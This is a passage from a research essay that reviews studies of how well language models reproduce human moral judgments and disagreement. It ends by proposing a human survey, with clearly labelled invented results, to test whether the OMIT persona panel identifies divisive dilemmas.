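In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and commenters judge how they behaved. The dilemmas average 32 human judgments each, and every judgment consists of a verdict ("acceptable" or "unacceptable") and a reason. The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then measured the gap between people and models in the share of "acceptable" verdicts.

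The average gap was 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. A council that drew its answers from all ten models had the smallest gap, at 22 points. Personas with an age, a gender and, in one version, a political leaning did slightly worse than the GPT models without personas. The gap widened as people agreed less, reaching about 34 points for the GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. That is the difference between a 50–50 split and an 84–16 split.

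The models did worst on the dilemmas that a panel is supposed to find, but they could still have ranked the dilemmas perfectly. Suppose that 50, 80 and 95 percent of people approve of the behaviour in three dilemmas, and that 80, 95 and 100 percent of a model's answers call it acceptable. The gap grows from 5 to 15 to 30 points as people disagree more, yet the model's answers still put the dilemmas in the right order from most to least divided. A widening gap therefore doesn't rule out a proxy that only has to rank dilemmas. Such a proxy would fail if the model gave one verdict to nearly everything, and there are signs of this too. Russo and colleagues found that on the most divided dilemmas even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

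The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but only 35.2 percent of people's, and autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions against 5.5 percent of people's. A theory panel might do better than a plain model here, because its prompts direct attention to five kinds of reason. Russo and colleagues tried a similar idea, prompting models with sets of values sampled from those that people had cited on similar topics, and alignment improved by 64.3 percent. However, they based both the values and their frequencies on what people had written, whereas OMIT takes its values from five philosophers and gives each one vote.

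The size of the gap is uncertain because the models didn't judge the same text as the commenters. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma so that the models wouldn't recognise forum posts from their training data. The retelling could have left out details that divided the commenters, who had judged the original posts.

A more capable panel model would not necessarily track disagreement better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what share of annotators had chosen a given label when labelling texts for hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. Some were reasoning models, trained by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. On texts where at least a third of the annotators chose the minority label, these models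 beat conventional models built on the same base in only 18 percent of comparisons.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs to find out why. The reasoning models mostly assumed that every annotator would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, whereas the conventional models considered how annotators' backgrounds might differ. Reasoning itself does not seem to cause the problem, because asking the conventional models to think step by step improved their predictions. These results may not apply to newer models or to moral decisions, because the reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which is now old, and deciding whether a post is angry is a different task from deciding whether to repay a debt.

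Ni and colleagues asked a model what share of annotators would choose a label. They also had it pick the most likely label ten times and counted the results. The direct question tracked human disagreement better in 95 percent of comparisons. Someone who wants to know which dilemmas divide people might therefore learn more by asking the panel model that question than by having it imitate five philosophers.

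### The same verdict on a different reading

A model can closely match people's average judgments on familiar cases and still miss what makes a case divisive. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research by rewording a few words in each. For example, a man who cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him became a man who does it to shave him. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

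On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 pairs, the new wording shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25.

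People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. In Schröder and colleagues' data, the average standard deviation of a scenario's ratings rose from about 1.6 points to 2.2. A campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.19, and a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones had 2.93. GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost identically, so its answers would not have shown that the second was more divisive. Some of the extra spread may reflect puzzlement, since one reworded scenario has someone closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. Current models probably notice changes in wording more reliably than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 did, but this is still a good test for any panel model, and it would be easy to repeat with personas.

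People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 items from the ETHICS dataset and, for most kinds of item, choose a reason from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of items. In the deontology items, someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty. People most often classified the excuse as irrelevant to the duty, while the models most often called it morally wrong.

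In one of these items, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked the excuse as irrelevant, presumably because thieves owe tolls like everyone else, whereas the models objected to the theft. The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, although people chose that principle most often for these items. Models may therefore be poor at predicting how people will divide over a promise to repay a debt. However, the human data are limited to three annotators per item, from a pool of five with broadly Central European backgrounds.

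Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found something similar in judgments of a whistleblower. A doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the doctor's moral character across these versions in broadly the same order as people did. But the models and people differed about the doctor's motives, which both rated on a six-point scale. In the human sample with the closest view of the events, people thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet, and somewhat keener to harm a colleague (by 0.66 points). Every model thought the reporting doctor was keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while the models' ratings of the wish to harm showed no consistent change.

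A panel can still rank dilemmas correctly when it gets people's reasons wrong. But people disagree about whistleblowers partly because some suspect their motives, and those who suspected hostility also judged the doctor's character more harshly. That link was weaker in four of the five models. MoralChoice has whistleblowing cases too, such as one about an employer who sprays banned pesticides. A Kantian and a utilitarian persona could easily disagree about whether to expose the employer, for reasons that have little to do with what the public would argue about. If the public is also divided, the panel will have matched it by luck, which is no reason to expect a match on the next dilemma.

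### Texts that divide both models and people

The best evidence for the proxy comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the text-labelling work of 14 published studies, which included tasks such as deciding whether a text was about taxes or about gun control. For each study, 13 models and the three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the same 100 texts using the same written rules.

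They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that apply the label. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they divide evenly. In the seven studies where the students agreed with each other more, it averaged 0.075 on texts that the students labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. With 13 models, one dissenter on every other text would give roughly 0.075, and two dissenters on every text would give roughly 0.250. The averages in the other seven studies were similar (0.085 and 0.239).

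The pattern also held for 165 crowd workers who had no part in designing the study. Nakamura and colleagues gave them the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. The workers disagreed more on the texts where the models agreed least. This is very close to what a defender of panels needs, a signal that is easy to get from models and that identifies the cases on which a new group of people will disagree.

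Most of that signal came from 13 models made by several companies, whereas OMIT's panel runs on one. But Nakamura and colleagues found that even most single models changed their labels more readily under small changes of prompt when the text was one that divided people. If persona prompts work partly by tipping close calls, as the close-call account of OMIT suggests, a panel could pick up the same signal, though five paraphrases of a neutral question could too.

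More importantly, the finding may not apply to morality, since none of the tasks was a moral dilemma and none of the models had a theory to follow. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared disagreement to ambiguous texts and vague rules. When they wrote clearer rules for one study, agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models improved too. Better instructions cannot settle a moral dilemma in this way, because two people may understand every word of the debt story and still disagree about repaying. OMIT's prompts also state both outcomes, which removes much of the vagueness that confused the models and students.

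Survey research gives more qualified support. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, built personas from the respondents to four large surveys in the United States and Germany. Each persona listed five facts about one respondent, and six models then predicted that respondent's answers to other questions. The test used 20 questions from each survey, ten on which the public was nearly unanimous and ten on which it was most divided. Personas helped the models reproduce the spread of answers on the divisive questions but made them less accurate on the near-unanimous ones.

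Personas can help on the questions where plain models struggle. Part of this effect may not depend on what the personas contain, because any prompt that scatters a model's answers will bring them closer to a divided public and further from a united one. But the choice of facts also mattered, since personas built from the facts that best predicted an answer in the survey data did better than those built from facts a language model had judged important.

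Lee and colleagues chose their five theories because philosophers discuss them widely, without any data on which attributes predict people's moral verdicts. The survey results suggest that using such data is a more promising way to choose. Fröhling and colleagues also knew which questions divided the public and picked their questions on that basis. Their personas helped to reproduce disagreement that a survey had already found, which doesn't show whether personas can find disagreement unaided.

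### What a forced yes or no leaves out

OMIT's personas have to answer yes or no, but people limited to those two answers may not be giving their real view. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the new options about 60 percent of the time. The compromise was generally more popular than either original option.

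In the debt dilemma, the obvious compromise is to pay in instalments. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 would do so, 25 would repay everything now and 15 would keep the money. A survey that offered them only "repay" and "keep" could produce anything from 85–15 in favour of repaying to 75–25 in favour of keeping, depending on how the 60 answered. It would not show that most of the group agree on paying in instalments.

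The same problem can occur within a panel. A Kantian and a utilitarian might both recommend instalments, but if the prompt forbids that answer, they may choose opposite sides, and OMIT then records a conflict even though the two theories agree. Letting the personas choose a compromise would fix this, but someone has to write the compromise. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested chose the new options 41 percent of the time when people had written them and 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. Human choices hardly differed between the two sets. The sets contained different dilemmas, which may explain the models' apparent preference for GPT-5's options, but a careful designer would still have people write them.

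A yes/no question also hides indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used data from earlier experiments in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and 17.31 percent of people's answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models listed in the paper, the figure ranged from 0.24 to 6.19 percent, even though each model answered the whole set 60 times at a temperature of 1.

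In another part of the study, they offered a coin flip as a third option. People often take such an option, but the models almost never did. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article on the research (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they "don't want to accept agency". If Hosseini is right, some people may choose it to avoid being the one who decided, even when they don't find the two options evenly balanced. The same people might well answer no in both of OMIT's frames.

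Indecision matters because an even split can arise in two ways. Half the public may firmly favor repaying the debt while half firmly oppose it, or nearly everyone may be torn and answer roughly at random. The entropy is 1 in both cases. A researcher looking for bitter controversies wants the first kind of dilemma, while one looking for hard personal decisions may prefer the second. Neither can distinguish the two kinds from a panel's single-word answers at temperature 0.

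### Asking people

As a rough first test, a researcher could run OMIT's five personas on the 1,618 Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected, which already have human judgments ranging from near-even splits to near-unanimity. This would take 8,090 calls and cost about four dollars at the prices Lee and colleagues paid. The researcher could then check whether the personas split more often on the dilemmas that had divided the commenters. But the commenters do not represent any country's public, and each dilemma has only one frame, so the result would not show whether OMIT's own filter finds human disagreement.

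Testing this requires people's answers to OMIT's dilemmas, including those the panel rejected. A reasonable sample would be 80 of the 218 selected dilemmas, 80 of the 256 unanimous ones and 80 of the other 183 rejected ones. The rejected dilemmas would have to come from Lee and colleagues' files or from a rebuilt pool.

Many studies of this kind use too few people. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed on the better action only about two thirds of the time, which is about as often as two random people would agree if the population divided 79 to 21. Three annotators are enough to show that people disagree in general, but too few to show which dilemmas they disagree on. If a population divides 70 to 30 on a dilemma, three people drawn at random from it will all agree 37 percent of the time.

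Getting 100 people to judge each of the two frames of the 240 sampled dilemmas would require 48,000 answers, or 24 from each of 2,000 people. The participants should be representative of a stated group, such as American adults, and nobody should see both frames of the same dilemma. At half a minute per answer and $12 an hour, paying them would cost about $4,800. After each yes or no, participants should also report whether they would have preferred to choose a compromise or a coin flip instead. This would keep the forced answers comparable with the panel's and show how often people wanted another option.

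People may lean towards inaction as well, so a single frame could give a false picture of which outcome they prefer. Let *a* be the share who answer yes in the action frame and *o* the share who answer yes in the omission frame. The estimated share who favour the outcome of acting is

*q* = (*a* + 1 − *o*) / 2.

If 50 percent would start the repayment and 30 percent would cancel a scheduled one, then *q* is (0.5 + 1 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. A general tendency to answer "no" doesn't change *q* if it lowers both shares equally. With 100 people per frame, the margin of error on *q* is about seven percentage points. *H*(*q*) measures how divided people are over the dilemma.

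The main statistic should be the difference in average *H*(*q*) between selected and rejected dilemmas, with each group of rejected dilemmas weighted by its size in the pool. The researcher should also report the rank correlation between *H*(*q*) and the number of conflict labels, counting rejected dilemmas as zero. Ni and colleagues' measure, the correlation between predicted and actual variance, would serve as a check. Because *H*(*q*) is an estimate, no predictor can achieve a perfect correlation. Correlating the results from two random halves of the participants would give a rough idea of how high the correlation can be.

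The panel also needs a rival. The cheapest is GPT-4.1-mini without a persona, asked what percentage of American adults would answer yes to each question. Here are two invented sets of results:

| | For the proxy | Against the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Average *H*(*q*), selected dilemmas | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average *H*(*q*), rejected dilemmas | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with number of labels | 0.45 | 0.05 |
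| Selected dilemmas among the 60 that divide people most (20 expected by chance) | 38 | 21 |
| Rank correlation for the rival's forecast | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If *H*(*q*) has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across dilemmas, a study of this size would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 between selected and rejected dilemmas. The gap of 0.02 in the last column would then be good evidence that the panel does little to help find questions that divide American adults, even if it is good at finding questions that language models handle badly.

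Some results would fall in between. The selected dilemmas might divide people more than the unanimous ones but no more than the 183 that failed OMIT's stricter filter. Any variation among the personas would then be as good a sign of human disagreement as a conflict between two theories, and naming the theories in conflict would add no information. Or panel disagreement might have a correlation of 0.45 with human disagreement, while asking the same model a single plain question achieved 0.60. The panel would then be a valid proxy for human disagreement, but there would be no reason to use it instead of the single question.
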